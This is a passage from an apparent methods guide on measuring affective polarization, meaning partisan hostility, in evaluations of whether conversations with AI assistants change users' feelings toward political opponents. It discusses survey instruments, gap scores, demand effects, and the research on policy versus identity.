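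Wagner notes that games like these are useful for measuring discrimination but tend to yield results for groups rather than a score for each person. When participants play only once, for example, researchers can compare the average gifts to opponents and allies but can't tell which individuals discriminated. Wagner cites some evidence that the games and the simpler ratings are related. In a study in Israel by Noam Gidron and colleagues, people's liking for parties correlated with behavioral measures of discrimination.

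Researchers can also end a study by inviting participants to a ten-minute chat with someone who disagrees with them about an issue such as immigration, and record who accepts. This tests avoidance more directly than a question about a hypothetical friend. But people also decline because they are busy or dislike political arguments, so a randomly chosen group of participants should instead be invited to chat with someone who agrees with them.

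A yes-or-no choice can fail to detect small differences between groups. Suppose 40% of a control group of 500 accept the chat with an opponent, compared with 45% of 500 people who have just talked to an AI assistant. The margin of error on that five-point difference is about six points either way, so the researchers could not rule out chance.

### Condemnation and harm

People can feel cold toward a group without condemning it morally. Someone can find golfers or teenagers irritating, for example, without thinking they are wicked. A question has to use moral language to measure condemnation. Eli Finkel and colleagues ask people whether members of the other party are immoral, are evil or lack integrity. Their items appear in the online appendix to *A New Measure of Affective Polarization* (2025).

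The wish to harm opponents is even further from ordinary dislike, and none of the instruments described so far measures it. Even a participant who gives an opponent nothing in a dictator game has only withheld a gift. To measure this wish, researchers usually ask people whether they would support harm done by others. A "partisan spite" scale measures support for actions by leaders of one's own party that hurt the other party and also harm the country, such as suppressing the other party's voters or news organizations. Other scales cover political violence.

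Because people may not take general questions about violence seriously, some researchers ask about a specific crime instead. In one experiment, respondents read about a person arrested for a political crime against the other party. The crime ranged from protesting without a permit to murder, and respondents chose a sentence from community service to more than twenty years in prison. A light sentence for a serious crime suggests tolerance of harm, though it may also reflect lenient views about prison.

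### The nine-item scale

Campos and Federico (2025), in *A New Measure of Affective Polarization*, tried to measure more aspects of this hostility with one short questionnaire. Their Affective Polarization Scale has three parts. *Othering* is the belief that the two parties' supporters are fundamentally different kinds of people. *Aversion* is disliking and avoiding the other party's supporters. *Moralization* is the sense that one's own party identity rests on right and wrong. The table paraphrases the scale's nine statements as a Democrat would see them.

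| Part | Statements |
|---|---|
| Othering | Democrats are very different from Republicans. Republicans live in a different world. Republicans act in ways Democrats could never understand. |
| Aversion | I would not want a Republican friend. I would want to stop seeing a friend who turned out to be Republican. There are Republicans I like, despite their politics (reverse-scored). |
| Moralization | My identity as a Democrat is connected to my core moral beliefs. It reflects my beliefs about right and wrong. It is rooted in moral principles. |

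People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). For the reverse-scored statement, a 7 counts as 1, a 6 as 2 and so on, so that a higher score always means more polarization.

The researchers gave 500 people 45 statements, 15 for each part. They then used *factor analysis* to find groups of statements that people tend to answer alike. A statement's *loading* measures how closely it goes with a group. The researchers dropped the statement about not wanting one's child to marry a member of the other party because its loading was below 0.40 on all three groups. Further rounds left 20 statements, which they cut to nine after testing them in a larger survey.

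Some statements were grouped unexpectedly. "Not to be trusted" was associated much more strongly with othering (a loading of 0.70) than with aversion (0.22), as was the complaint that most of the other side lack a moral compass. When the researchers replaced the statements about respondents' own moral identity with six that condemned the other side, the analysis suggested two groups instead of three. In these data, the people who condemned their opponents were largely those who saw them as alien.

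As a result, the final scale has no statements about distrust and none that condemn anyone. Its moralization part doesn't measure hostility, since a person can identify with a party on principle and still think well of the other side. Its aversion part is mostly about friendship. An evaluator who wants to measure condemnation would do better to use Finkel's items.

Campos and Federico checked the scale in several ways:

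- **Structure.** In three further surveys, with 501, 1,346 and 2,004 people, a model with three related parts fitted the answers far better than a model with a single underlying attitude. The structure was the same for Democrats and Republicans.
- **Overlap.** Othering correlated with each of the other two parts at 0.50 to 0.60, but aversion and moralization correlated at only about 0.25.
- **Reliability.** The three statements in each part gave consistent results. When the same people answered again months later, aversion scores were more stable than othering or moralization scores.
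- **Links to older measures.** People with the highest possible total had a wider difference between their two thermometer ratings than people with the lowest, by 44% to 69% of the possible range. In one survey, however, aversion had no link to this difference once the other two parts were taken into account.
- **Links to support for harm.** Aversion predicted support for political violence much better than othering did, and moralization did not predict it.

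The total score can hide differences in othering, aversion and moralization. One Democrat might average 6 on othering, 2 on aversion and 7 on moralization, and another 6, 7 and 2. Both average 5 overall, but only the second wants to drop Republican friends. The total can also obscure how hostility relates to political knowledge. People with higher totals knew less about politics in one survey and more in another, because aversion went with less knowledge and moralization with more, and the balance between the two differed across the surveys.

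These checks show that the scale can rank people. They don't show that it can detect the effect of a ten-minute conversation, and a statement about ending friendships may well be slow to change. (Anyone looking for the scale should also know that McMurtrie, Philipp and colleagues have published a different one under the same name.)

### How pleasant and how intense

Two people can dislike a party equally while one is furious and the other hardly cares. Psychologists therefore distinguish *valence*, how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is, from *arousal*, how activated or calm the person is. Kasper, Bakker and colleagues (2025) measured both in *Beyond Valence*, surveying about a thousand people in each of three countries, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States.

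Dutch and British participants rated the valence of their feelings about each of five parties from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive). They also rated the arousal, or intensity, of those feelings from 0 (very mild) to 10 (very intense). Americans answered similar questions about Democrats and Republicans on scales from 0 to 100.

Later in the same survey, the Dutch participants also rated how much they liked each party. These ratings correlated with valence at 0.90, which is close to the most one could expect from two versions of the same question. The researchers concluded that the thermometer measures valence. They tested this only in the Netherlands, with a scale from dislike to liking rather than from cold to warm, so applying their conclusion to the American thermometer relies on a plausible assumption.

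Arousal, the intensity of people's feelings about a party, was partly separate from how much they liked or disliked it. In all three countries, people who liked a party more also reported more intense feelings about it, but the feelings of people who strongly disliked a party ranged from very mild to intense. Dislike was most consistently intense when the party was the Republicans or one of Europe's populist radical-right parties.

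An evaluator who records only the thermometer rating can therefore miss a real change. If a conversation leaves a user's rating of opponents at 20 but lowers the intensity from 9 to 3, the user still dislikes them but is much calmer about it.

It is less clear how much arousal matters. In Britain, it was more closely linked than valence to taking part in politics and following the news, but in the United States neither was linked to support for political violence. In the British data, valence alone explained much of the variation in anger, fear, disappointment and pride, and adding arousal explained only another 2 to 7 percentage points. Kasper and colleagues also averaged arousal over all parties, including the ones people liked, so their average measures how worked up people get about politics in general. An evaluator studying hostility would use only the arousal rating for the other side.

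### The gap score

Most studies of affective polarization combine two thermometer ratings into a *gap score*:

gap = ingroup warmth − outgroup warmth

A gap of 0 means equal warmth toward both sides, and a negative gap means that the user prefers the other side. The change in the gap after a conversation has two parts:

change in gap = change in ingroup warmth − change in outgroup warmth

The same change in the gap can come from very different changes in feeling, as these invented results show.

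| What happened | Own side | Other side | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| User cools toward own side | 70 | 20 | 50 |
| User warms toward other side | 80 | 30 | 50 |
| User cools toward both | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| User warms toward both | 90 | 30 | 60 |

In the second row, the gap shrinks by 10 points although the user feels no warmer toward either side. In the fourth row, it shrinks by the same amount although the user becomes more hostile to the other side. In the last row, the user warms to the other side by 10 points, but the gap doesn't change. A developer who tried only to reduce the gap could therefore succeed by making users feel colder toward both sides.

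Subtracting one side's rating from the other's makes sense in an ordinary survey because some people rate everybody high and others rate everybody low, and subtraction removes the effect of that habit. But an experiment with before-and-after measurement already removes it by comparing each person's second rating of the other side with their first.

The gap can also make a real effect harder to detect. Suppose a conversation raises outgroup warmth by 4 points and leaves ingroup warmth alone. If each rating has a standard deviation of 20, the effect on outgroup warmth is d = 4 / 20 = 0.20. If the two ratings are unrelated, the gap has a standard deviation of about 28, and the same 4 points give d = 0.14. (When people who rate one side highly also tend to rate the other highly, the loss is smaller and can even become a gain.)

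Studies of real surveys support reporting the two ratings separately. In *Love, Loathing or Both*, Grünewald, Buntfuß and Leininger repeated two earlier studies of affective polarization with ingroup and outgroup feeling added, and found that quite different combinations of the two lay behind the results. *In-Party Love, Out-Party Hate, and Affective Polarization in Twelve Established Democracies* found that dislike of other parties had come to outweigh affection for one's own. Overall polarization had not risen in most of the countries, so the gap score alone would not have shown this shift.

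An AI evaluation should use outgroup warmth as its main result, because that rating measures hostility. Ingroup warmth is still worth asking about, because if both ratings rise by the same amount, the conversation may just have put people in a good mood. A rating of an unrelated group, such as dentists, could help check for this.

### More than two parties

The gap score assumes one ingroup and one outgroup. In early 2021, the Dutch parliament had 13 parties, and a voter might have liked three of them. Researchers therefore have to decide whether a person can have several ingroups, whether large parties should count for more than small ones, and whether to include people who don't feel close to any party.

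One option is to subtract the average rating of all other parties from the rating of the favorite. Another is to calculate how widely a person's ratings are spread. Kasper, Schumacher and Bakker (2025), in *Establishing the construct and predictive validity of brief measures of affective polarization*, use a version of the spread that gives each party a weight equal to its share of the vote:

spread = √( Σ vote share × (rating − weighted average rating)² )

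Suppose three parties have 50%, 30% and 20% of the vote, and a voter rates them 8, 6 and 1 out of 10. The weighted average is 6, and the spread is √(0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 25) = √7, or about 2.6.

The spread has the same flaw as the gap. If this voter's rating of the favorite party drops from 8 to 6, the weighted average falls to 5 and the spread to 2.0, although the voter doesn't like any party better. Someone who rates every party 0 has a spread of zero and so appears unpolarized.

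Asking about every party also takes time. In the Dutch data, scores from only three parties had an average correlation of 0.52 with scores from all 13, and scores from five parties averaged 0.70. Results were better when the chosen parties were large and ideologically varied. In many countries, three to five well-chosen parties were enough.

Wagner suggests that researchers could often measure hostility toward particular parties instead of polarization across a whole party system, which is harder to measure. Evaluators of AI assistants can also ask about *issue opponents*, people who disagree with the user on one named issue, whatever their party. Dana's question about people who want fewer immigrants, for example, would work as well in Amsterdam as in Ohio.

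## Whether the hostility measures are valid

*Construct validity* is the degree to which an instrument measures the thing it is named after. A thermometer rating of "Republicans" would be a poor measure of hostility toward Republican voters if people were really rating Donald Trump. Political scientists were slow to check for such problems. Fiorina (2024), in *What About Affective Polarization?*, complains that they used the thermometer to study affective polarization for more than a decade before they seriously asked whether it measures feeling or something else, such as disagreement about policy. (This is the same Morris Fiorina who argued that most voters were still centrists.)

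A measure can misstate how hostile people are and still show accurately whether a conversation changed their hostility. If everyone rates opponents ten points too coldly, both before and after the conversation and in the control group, the error cancels out when researchers subtract one average from another. Most criticism of the thermometer concerns errors of this kind, which exaggerate how much Americans dislike each other. Errors that the conversation itself creates are a bigger problem for experiments with AI assistants.

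### Whom people picture

Druckman and Levendusky's 2017 survey, in which social distance behaved differently from the other measures, also tested whom people have in mind when they rate a party. It randomly varied whether the questions named the parties, their candidates and elected officials, or their voters. People rated the other side's politicians more negatively than its voters, and when the question named only the party, they seemed to think mainly of politicians. Jon Kingzette's *Who Do You Loathe?* (2021) likewise concludes that questions about the opposing "party" vastly overstate Americans' animosity toward each other, because the answers mix disdain for leaders with disdain for ordinary people.

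Naming voters only partly solves this, because people may picture unusual voters. In *(Mis)estimating Affective Polarization*, Druckman, Klar and colleagues (2022) surveyed Americans three times in the summer of 2019, about a week apart. In the second survey, 550 people described the typical Democrat and Republican. In the third, participants described themselves.

| Description | Share who said this of a typical party supporter | Share of partisans who said it of themselves |
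|---|---|---|
| Ideological (liberal Democrat or conservative Republican) | 69% | 38% |
| Moderate | 22% | 51% |
| Frequently talks about politics | 64% | 27% |
| Both ideological and frequently talks about politics | 49% | 14% |

The two columns are not quite comparable, because respondents classified one typical supporter rather than estimating a percentage. But about half of the partisans were moderates, so a well-informed respondent would have called the typical supporter moderate, and only 22% of respondents did.

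The other participants in the second survey rated members of both parties. The researchers told them they were rating ordinary people and randomly gave them one of 12 descriptions, from plain "Republicans" to "Conservative Republicans who frequently talk about politics". Supporters of the other party who were ideological and talked about politics frequently got an average thermometer rating of 32. Moderates who talked about it occasionally got 47, and moderates who rarely did got 56, which is warmer than neutral. Adding only that people "rarely" talk about politics raised ratings by 19 points.

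Druckman and colleagues also combined the thermometer with trait, trust and social distance questions in an index from 0 to 1. On this index, respondents rated members of the other party who had no description within 0.04 of those described as ideological and talkative, so they seem to imagine someone like that by default. Their dislike is probably sincere, but it is directed at a small minority of the other party.

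A conversation with an AI assistant could change whom a user pictures when rating a group. Suppose Dana's rating of people who want fewer immigrants rises from 40 to 50. She may feel warmer toward the same people as before, or she may now imagine a worried neighbor instead of a shouting activist. The second change is still worth having because she thinks better of the group as a whole, but she may dislike shouting activists as much as ever. An evaluator could distinguish the two changes by also asking her to rate a more specific group, such as people who want fewer immigrants and frequently argue about it. If that rating stays the same while the general one rises, Dana has probably changed her idea of who her opponents are.

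### Dislike of politics itself

Some apparent hostility may be distaste for politics in general. Klar, Krupnikov and Ryan (2018), in *Affective Polarization or Partisan Disdain?*, tested this with a familiar survey question. They asked 2,030 Americans early in 2016, and 2,136 that summer, how happy they would be if a son or daughter married a Democrat, and then asked the same about a Republican. They asked no other political questions before the experiment. They told one group that the future in-law frequently talked about politics, told another that the in-law rarely did, and told a third nothing about this.

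More people were unhappy about an in-law from the other party when that person often talked about politics. Only about 20% of participants were happy about an in-law from their own party and unhappy about one from the other, the pattern expected of someone who objects to the other party in particular. Fiorina adds that parents in this study objected even to someone from their own party if that person talked about politics a lot.

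The two experiments gave conflicting results on what people assume when a question gives no details. In the 2019 survey, people rated a plain "Republican" almost as coldly as a talkative conservative one. In the 2016 surveys, a plain Republican in-law caused about as much unhappiness as one who rarely talked about politics. The reason for the difference is unclear, but the 2016 surveys asked about a single person and avoided politics beforehand, and either might have brought a less political person to mind.

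Distaste for politics cannot explain all of the hostility, because strong partisans were much unhappier than weak ones about having an in-law from the other party, however much the in-law talked about politics. How much strong partisans differ from weak ones also depends on how hostility is measured. Bankert and Zingher (2026) show that measures of hostility, including social distance scales, relate differently to the strength of people's partisanship.

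A long argument with an assistant could easily leave a user tired of politics. If the user then rates opponents five points lower, the user's rating of their own side helps show whether fatigue is the reason, because someone who is merely tired of politics should rate both sides lower.

### Survey artifacts

Most evidence that Americans have become more hostile comes from the thermometer ratings in the American National Election Studies (ANES). In *Testing the Robustness of the ANES Feeling Thermometer Indicators of Affective Polarization*, Tyler and Iyengar (2023) tested whether the survey's design exaggerates the trend. For comparison, they used the General Social Survey, which has far fewer political questions.

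The ANES takes about two hours over two interviews and is almost entirely about politics, so it may put off people who don't care much about parties. It does overrepresent strong partisans. But giving them the same weight as in the General Social Survey only reduced the increase in the gap score from 1978 to 2020 from 30.9 points to 29.3. In a separate test, 1,164 General Social Survey participants answered the ANES questionnaire and were about as polarized as ANES respondents with equally strong party ties.

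ANES respondents answer about 70 questions about parties and candidates before they reach the party thermometers, which might prime them to respond in a more partisan mood. Researchers tested this in an experiment with 1,000 people. Half answered about 40 political questions, the other half answered questions about phones, food and leisure, and then everyone rated the parties. The gap score was 2.7 points lower in the group that answered political questions, with a standard error of 3.0, so the questions may have had no effect.

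**Interview mode.** Until 2012, interviewers questioned everyone in person. Some respondents answered online in 2012 and 2016, and their gap scores were 7.9 and 8.8 points higher, respectively, than those of people interviewed face to face. This change exaggerates the trend. Between 1980 and 2020, the gap score rose by 27.1 points across all respondents, but by an estimated 18.9 if every interview had been face to face.

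Hostility has therefore grown, though perhaps by a third less than the usual chart suggests. (Both researchers have worked for the ANES, as they disclose, so they are not disinterested. They did register their plan for the priming experiment in advance.)

Interview mode matters little for an AI experiment in which everyone answers online, because it affects all groups alike. The priming result is also reassuring, because it suggests that merely thinking about politics does not make people much more hostile. But it doesn't rule out an increase of about three points in the gap score, which is about the size of the differences in warmth that Lin and colleagues found in Canada.

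Selection bias is harder to dismiss. *Selecting Out of "Politics"* (Groenendyk, Krupnikov and colleagues, 2024) found in eight studies that people who dislike conflict tend to avoid surveys and discussions labeled "political". These people may never sign up for a study advertised as a "political conversation with an AI". Random assignment makes the groups comparable, but it can't show how the assistant would affect people who stayed away.

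### Cheap talk

Fiorina accepts that ratings of the other party have fallen, but doubts that they show hatred. Survey answers have no consequences for the people who give them, so people can use them to show support for their own party. Similarly, two friends who support rival baseball teams may share a beer at a game and still give the other team's fans the lowest possible rating.

Fiorina cites a survey by Eitan Hersh in eight northeastern states that compared partisan hostility with sports rivalry. Between 17% and 20% of baseball fans would be upset if their child married a fan of a rival team. The figures were 19% for a Democratic in-law and 32% for a Republican one. Hersh concluded that respondents were offering "a lot of hot air" in both cases.

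The evidence of cheerleading is stronger for answers about facts. Partisans often give false answers that flatter their side, for instance about inflation under a president from the other party. When researchers pay people for correct answers, nearly half of these errors disappear. Some researchers dispute that this shows cheerleading, and it applies to feelings only by analogy, because there is no "correct" rating of Republicans to pay for. Fiorina also cites studies in which people said they would discriminate against the other party's supporters but hardly did so in practice. In another study he cites, of Americans and Israelis, the main negative emotion was disappointment, not hatred.

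Fiorina also doubts the measures because of international comparisons. One ranking by thermometer scores puts the United States thirteenth among twenty democracies and Switzerland first as the most polarized, although few people think of Switzerland as a deeply resentful country. This is a good reason not to take the scores literally. But it is hard to compare countries that have different numbers of parties, and a measure that ranks countries badly could still detect a change in one person's feelings.

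Fiorina knows of no evidence that surveys understate affective polarization. Tyler and Iyengar suggest that people may hide their dislike in face-to-face interviews, in which case the colder online ratings are more honest. The thermometer also misses more hostility than it used to, because it stops at 0 and the share of ANES partisans who gave the other party that rating rose from 8% in 2000 to 40% in 2020.

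The 2026 review *Measuring affective polarization* names no best measure. It concludes that researchers must match the measure to their question, because results depend on the target, the kind of reaction, whether an interviewer is present and the balance of power between the parties. An evaluator should ask about ordinary people if the concern is that an assistant turns users against their neighbors, and about politicians if the concern is that it undermines trust in them. In the second case, respondents' tendency to think of politicians is no longer a flaw.

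### When the opponents change during the conversation

Asking about issue opponents avoids the confusion between politicians and voters. But if the question refers to "people who disagree with you about immigration", a conversation that changes the user's mind can also change who those people are.

Suppose an assistant persuades Dana to lower her support for admitting more immigrants from 70 to 45. Before the conversation, the people who disagreed with her wanted fewer immigrants, and she rated them at 40. Now she leans toward admitting fewer, so the people who disagree with her are her former allies, whom she rates at 75. Her rating of people who disagree with her rises by 35 points even if her feelings about both groups haven't changed.

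| Dana's feelings | People who want fewer immigrants | People who want more | "People who disagree with you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | 40 | 75 | 40 |
| Afterward, if her feelings stay the same | 40 | 75 | 75 |
| Afterward, if her feelings switch with her opinion | 75 | 40 | 40 |

In the second row, Dana appears to have lost her hostility, though her feelings haven't changed. In the third row, she has turned against her former allies and warmed to her former opponents, but her answer is the same as before. The gap score is also misleading. If it is calculated as her warmth toward people who agree with her minus her warmth toward people who disagree, it drops from 35 to −35 in the second row.

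Only some users cross the midpoint, but they can shift the average noticeably. If feelings stay the same, the false change in average warmth is

false change = share who cross × (warmth toward former allies − warmth toward former opponents)

If 10% of users cross and all of them feel as Dana does, this is 0.10 × (75 − 40) = 3.5 points, about as large as the real differences in the Canadian experiment. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study, 48% of the initial opponents who talked to AI crossed. At that rate, it would be almost 17 points.

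A control group does not remove the error, because few people change sides after chatting about an unrelated topic such as house plants. The error also grows as an assistant persuades more people, so an evaluator comparing several assistants might find that the most persuasive ones reduced hostility the most, even if none of them had affected it.

The evaluator can solve this by naming a fixed position. Before the conversation, the evaluator records Dana's side, and both times asks her about "people who want the country to admit fewer immigrants". Tyler and Iyengar took a similar precaution in their priming experiment. They defined each person's own party by an answer the survey company had collected before the experiment, so the political questions could not affect which party counted as the other side.

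Asking about people on both sides is better still. If researchers ask Dana only about people who want fewer immigrants, they can't learn that Dana now despises the people who want more. Asking about both sides also works for users who start at exactly 50 and have no opponents yet.

Excluding everyone who changed sides would not help. The conversation influences who changes sides, so the remaining users would no longer be comparable with the control group.

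### Guessing the aim

Participants may also report warmth that they don't feel. If an assistant spends ten minutes explaining to Dana why decent people want less immigration, and a survey then asks how she feels about those people, she can probably guess which answer the researchers want. An *experimenter demand effect* occurs when participants adjust their answers to fit what they think the researchers expect. People who talked about house plants don't get this hint, so comparing the groups won't remove the bias.

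The largest direct test for political surveys is by Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*. They repeated five well-known experiments in surveys of more than 12,000 people and randomly told some participants what the researchers expected to find. The demand effect is then the difference between two treatment effects:

demand effect = effect among people who know the hypothesis − effect among people who don't

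If a conversation raised warmth by 6 points among people who knew the hypothesis and by 5 among people who didn't, the demand effect would be 1 point. Mummolo and Peterson found no detectable demand effect on average. Even a 25-cent bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis produced one in only some of the experiments.

Without any help, 33% of participants picked the right hypothesis from a list of six or seven, about twice the rate expected by chance. But many failed to pick it even after the researchers told them what it was. This suggests that participants did not try to please the researchers because they were barely reading, an explanation that *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, attributes to Sood. People who have just spent ten minutes talking with an assistant are probably more attentive,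 so the reassuring result may not apply to them.

Economists have tried to estimate how large the bias can be. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, hinted to participants what result they wanted, to see how far the hints could move behavior. Across 11 standard tasks, the bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations. In the World Bank's *More Experimenter Demand Effects*, much stronger hints moved people by about 0.6 standard deviations, and few people did the opposite of what the researchers wanted.

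The researchers consider typical demand effects modest, but effects of AI conversations can be modest too. If the thermometer has a standard deviation of 20 points, a demand effect of 0.13 standard deviations is 2.6 points, and one of 0.6 is 12 points. A bias of 2.6 points would account for most of a 4-point rise in warmth. The larger figure, from stronger hints, is probably a worst case, since few studies push participants so openly.

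Later tests have also found little bias. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* (2024), Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues pushed participants in opposite directions in the two conditions they were comparing, as a dishonest researcher might. They could not eliminate or reverse any of four classic results, in the laboratory or with two online groups. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* reports the same for 2,254 people in tasks that included a dictator game. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that the potential impact is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with it.

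These studies mostly used games, short texts and hypothetical choices. They don't show how people rate their opponents after an assistant has defended them. They also don't rule out a related bias, in which people claim to be tolerant because tolerance is respectable, regardless of what they think the researchers want. Some evidence suggests that this bias affects reported attitudes toward parties less than attitudes toward race. Druckman and colleagues note that indirect tests of partisan feeling, which are harder to fake, agree closely with what people openly report.

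Asking the same question before and after a conversation might make the study's aim more obvious, but it may also tempt people to repeat their first answer. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, tested the net result in six experiments with 13,163 people, with and without a "before" question. Effects were slightly smaller when people had answered the question before. They still recommend asking twice, because the gain in precision usually outweighs this reduction. According to an earlier study they cite, detecting an effect of d = 0.2 takes about 1,000 participants with only an "after" question and between 200 and 600 with both.

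An evaluator can test for demand effects by adapting Mummolo and Peterson's method. Before the conversation, a random half of the participants read that the researchers expect people to become warmer toward their opponents, and the other half read that the researchers expect people to become colder. If the conversation's measured effect is about the same in both halves, a wish to please the researchers is unlikely to explain it.

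## Whether hostility is just disagreement

Even a perfect measure of hostility might really be measuring disagreement. If Dana feels cold toward people who want fewer immigrants, it may be only because she objects to that policy. Huddy and Yair (2021) sort explanations of hostility between parties into policy-based and group-based ones. If the policy-based explanations are right, an evaluator who has measured opinion change learns little by also asking about hostility.

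The argument against separating the two has four steps:

1. People dislike their opponents because of what those opponents believe.
2. A party label signals what a person believes.
3. People who rate the other party coldly are therefore mostly recording disagreement.
4. Changing people's opinions should therefore change their feelings too.

Dana's question identifies people by their belief ("people who want fewer immigrants"), so no one has to infer the belief from a party label. But most of the research has people rate parties, so most of the dispute is about how much of a party rating is a rating of policies.

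### Strangers with a party, a policy or both

Ordinary surveys can't show whether hostility toward a party is just disagreement with its positions. A Democrat who dislikes Republicans may dislike the group or its positions, and would give the same rating either way. Orr and Huber (2020), in *The Policy Basis of Measured Partisan Animosity in the United States*, tried to separate the two by asking respondents how warmly they felt toward invented people, with each characteristic chosen at random. One such person might be a South Carolinian who enjoys watching sports, is a Democrat and wants the federal government to make it easier to buy a gun. Some respondents learned the person's party, some learned a policy view, and some learned both.

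Sharing a party raised warmth about 71% as much as sharing a policy view when respondents knew only one of the two. When they knew both, the effect of party fell by about 52% and the effect of policy by only about 10%. The table shows what these percentages imply if a shared policy view on its own raises warmth by 20 points.

| What respondents knew | Effect of sharing a party | Effect of sharing a policy view |
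|---|---|---|
| Party only | 14.2 | |
| Policy view only | | 20 |
| Both | 6.8 | 18 |

On these numbers, a stranger from the other party who agrees with the respondent gets a rating about 11 points warmer than one from the respondent's own party who disagrees (18 − 6.8). Orr and Huber found that people preferred the opponent who agreed with them to the member of their own party who didn't. The pattern held on immigration, guns, welfare, abortion and the rights of same-sex couples, even among the strongest partisans. It also held when respondents were asked how they would feel about their daughter marrying the stranger.

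The large effect of a policy view supports the claim that people dislike opponents for their beliefs. The drop in the effect of party supports the claim that labels signal beliefs, since a label matters less once people know the beliefs behind it. In a second test, which gave similar evidence, respondents imagined seating guests at a friend's wedding and chose three things to learn about each guest. About 20% asked for the guest's party, far fewer than asked about hobbies or personality. When they could also ask for policy views, requests for party fell by 30%.

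A little arithmetic shows how someone with no party feeling at all could seem to have plenty. Suppose Dana cares only about agreement on guns, which is worth 20 points of warmth to her. She believes that 85% of people in her own party agree with her and 15% of people in the other party do. If she knows only a stranger's party, she will rate a member of her own party more warmly by

20 × (0.85 − 0.15) = 14 points.

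That is 70% of the policy effect, almost exactly what Orr and Huber found. If Dana cared only about guns, party would stop mattering once she knew the stranger's view on guns. In the experiments, about half of party's effect remained. That half could be real feeling about the party, or it could be disagreement about everything the description left out, because a Republican who agrees with Dana about guns probably still disagrees with her about taxes.

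There is also evidence that beliefs affect how people feel about politicians. In a survey experiment, *How Ideology Fuels Affective Polarization* (2016) found that larger ideological differences between political figures made people's feelings about them more polarized, especially among people with strong ideological commitments.

### The case for identity

Iyengar and colleagues argue that hostility is more than disagreement. In 2012 they pointed out that people favor their own group even when the groups are trivial, and that policy views are only weakly linked to feelings about the parties. In their 2019 review they traced hostility to party membership as a social identity. Mason adds that committed partisans behave like sports fans, who enjoy the other team's losses as well as their own team's wins.

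The sports comparison doesn't settle the question, because someone who cares only about abortion law also has a reason to celebrate when the other party loses. Mason's best-known finding is ambiguous too. Strong partisans whose ideology is moderate or mixed are much less hostile than those whose ideology matches their party. Mason attributes this to the two matching identities reinforcing each other. But people whose ideology matches their party also disagree with the other party about more things, so the policy view predicts the same result.

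Dias and Lelkes (2021), in *The Nature of Affective Polarization*, offer the best experimental case that party identity drives hostility. They start from a weakness in vignette experiments like Orr and Huber's, which is that policy views signal party just as party labels signal policy views. Someone who reads that a stranger wants to restrict abortion will probably guess that the stranger is a Republican, and someone who reads that a Democrat wants looser gun laws may see a disloyal Democrat. Participants who seem to be reacting to a policy may therefore be reacting to the stranger's party or loyalty to it.

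The researchers first confirmed in a representative survey that people could easily tell the parties apart on the issues used in earlier studies. They called such views "party-branded". They then looked for equally prominent issues that people did not connect with either party, and ran four experiments with descriptions of strangers.

Adding a party-branded view to the description almost erased the effect of the stranger's party, while adding an unbranded view cut it by only about a third. Respondents can tell from either kind of view whether they disagree with the stranger, but only from a branded one can they also tell whether the stranger is loyal to a party. Dias and Lelkes therefore attribute most of the difference to loyalty.

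In another of the experiments, the researchers randomly linked unbranded views to a party. These views then had effects like those of branded ones. The content of the views stayed the same and only their link to a party changed, so this result is the strongest evidence against the policy account, which holds that people dislike opponents for what they believe.

A defender of the policy account could argue that the party connection changed what respondents assumed about the stranger's other opinions. Dias and Lelkes tested this for views that conflicted with the stranger's own party and report that these assumptions did not explain the effect.

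In *Is affective polarization driven by identity, loyalty, or substance?*, Orr, Fowler and Huber (2023) reanalyzed earlier studies and found that the results also fit people who care only about policy agreement, as in the arithmetic about guns. They also showed that it is difficult to change respondents' beliefs about a stranger's party identity without changing their beliefs about the stranger's policies, or vice versa. When loyalty and agreement conflicted, partisans cared much more about agreement. Orr, Fowler and Huber don't rule out an effect of identity, but they conclude that there is little convincing evidence for one and that finding it would take new research designs.

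The choice of issues may explain part of the disagreement. In *Policy, Not Partisanship, Drives Affective Polarization*, Grady Anderson, a student at Florida State University, drew 50 policies at random from a list of 261 and had 2,822 people rate six strangers each. Anderson reports that party never mattered more than policy, and that how much each mattered depended on how important the respondent found the issue. This is a student poster, so it deserves less weight than the journal articles, but drawing issues at random is a sensible answer to the complaint that researchers choose issues that suit their theory.

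The two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Dias and Lelkes accept that policy views together affect thermometer ratings more than party does. For social closeness, they found the two effects about equal. So policy disagreement probably makes up a good part of what the thermometer measures in the United States, and a smaller part of what questions about friends and neighbors measure. The dispute is mainly about what else these questions and ratings measure.

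Neither explanation accounts for much of the difference between one partisan and another. If attachment to a party produced hostility, the most attached people should be the most hostile. Bankert and Zingher surveyed 1,003 Americans in August 2024 and found correlations of only 0.11 to 0.15 between strength of partisanship and three measures of hostility, which means that it explained about 2% of the variation. In the American National Election Studies the correlation was higher, but still only 0.31 in 2024. (Identity theorists can reply that belonging to a side at all may be enough.)

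Strong opinions were also a weak predictor of hostility. Among strong partisans, the most ideological rated the other party about 12 points colder than moderates did, other things being equal. Strong views on abortion or government services were associated with a difference of 4 to 6 points, and strong views on immigration with no reliable difference. Regular churchgoers rated the other party 16 points warmer than people who never attended services, a larger difference than any of the political ones. These measures capture how strongly people hold their own views, which is only a rough guide to how much they disagree with the other party.

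### Concept, correlation and cause

All these vignette experiments varied a stranger's beliefs, not the respondent's, so they can't test the last step of the argument, that changing people's opinions should change their feelings. Whether hostility is "really" disagreement involves three separate questions, each of which needs different evidence.

Opinion and hostility are different concepts, because it makes sense to describe a person who has changed on one and stayed the same on the other, as in the table of Dana's possible results. This would be true even if no such person existed, so no experiment is needed to show it. But an evaluator can't learn from it how often one changes without the other.

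Another question is whether they are *correlated* across people, so that those with stronger opinions also tend to be more hostile. In the United States they are. Lauterwasser (2022), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Something*, found that Americans' answers to questions about opinions and feelings were more closely related in 2016 than in 1992.

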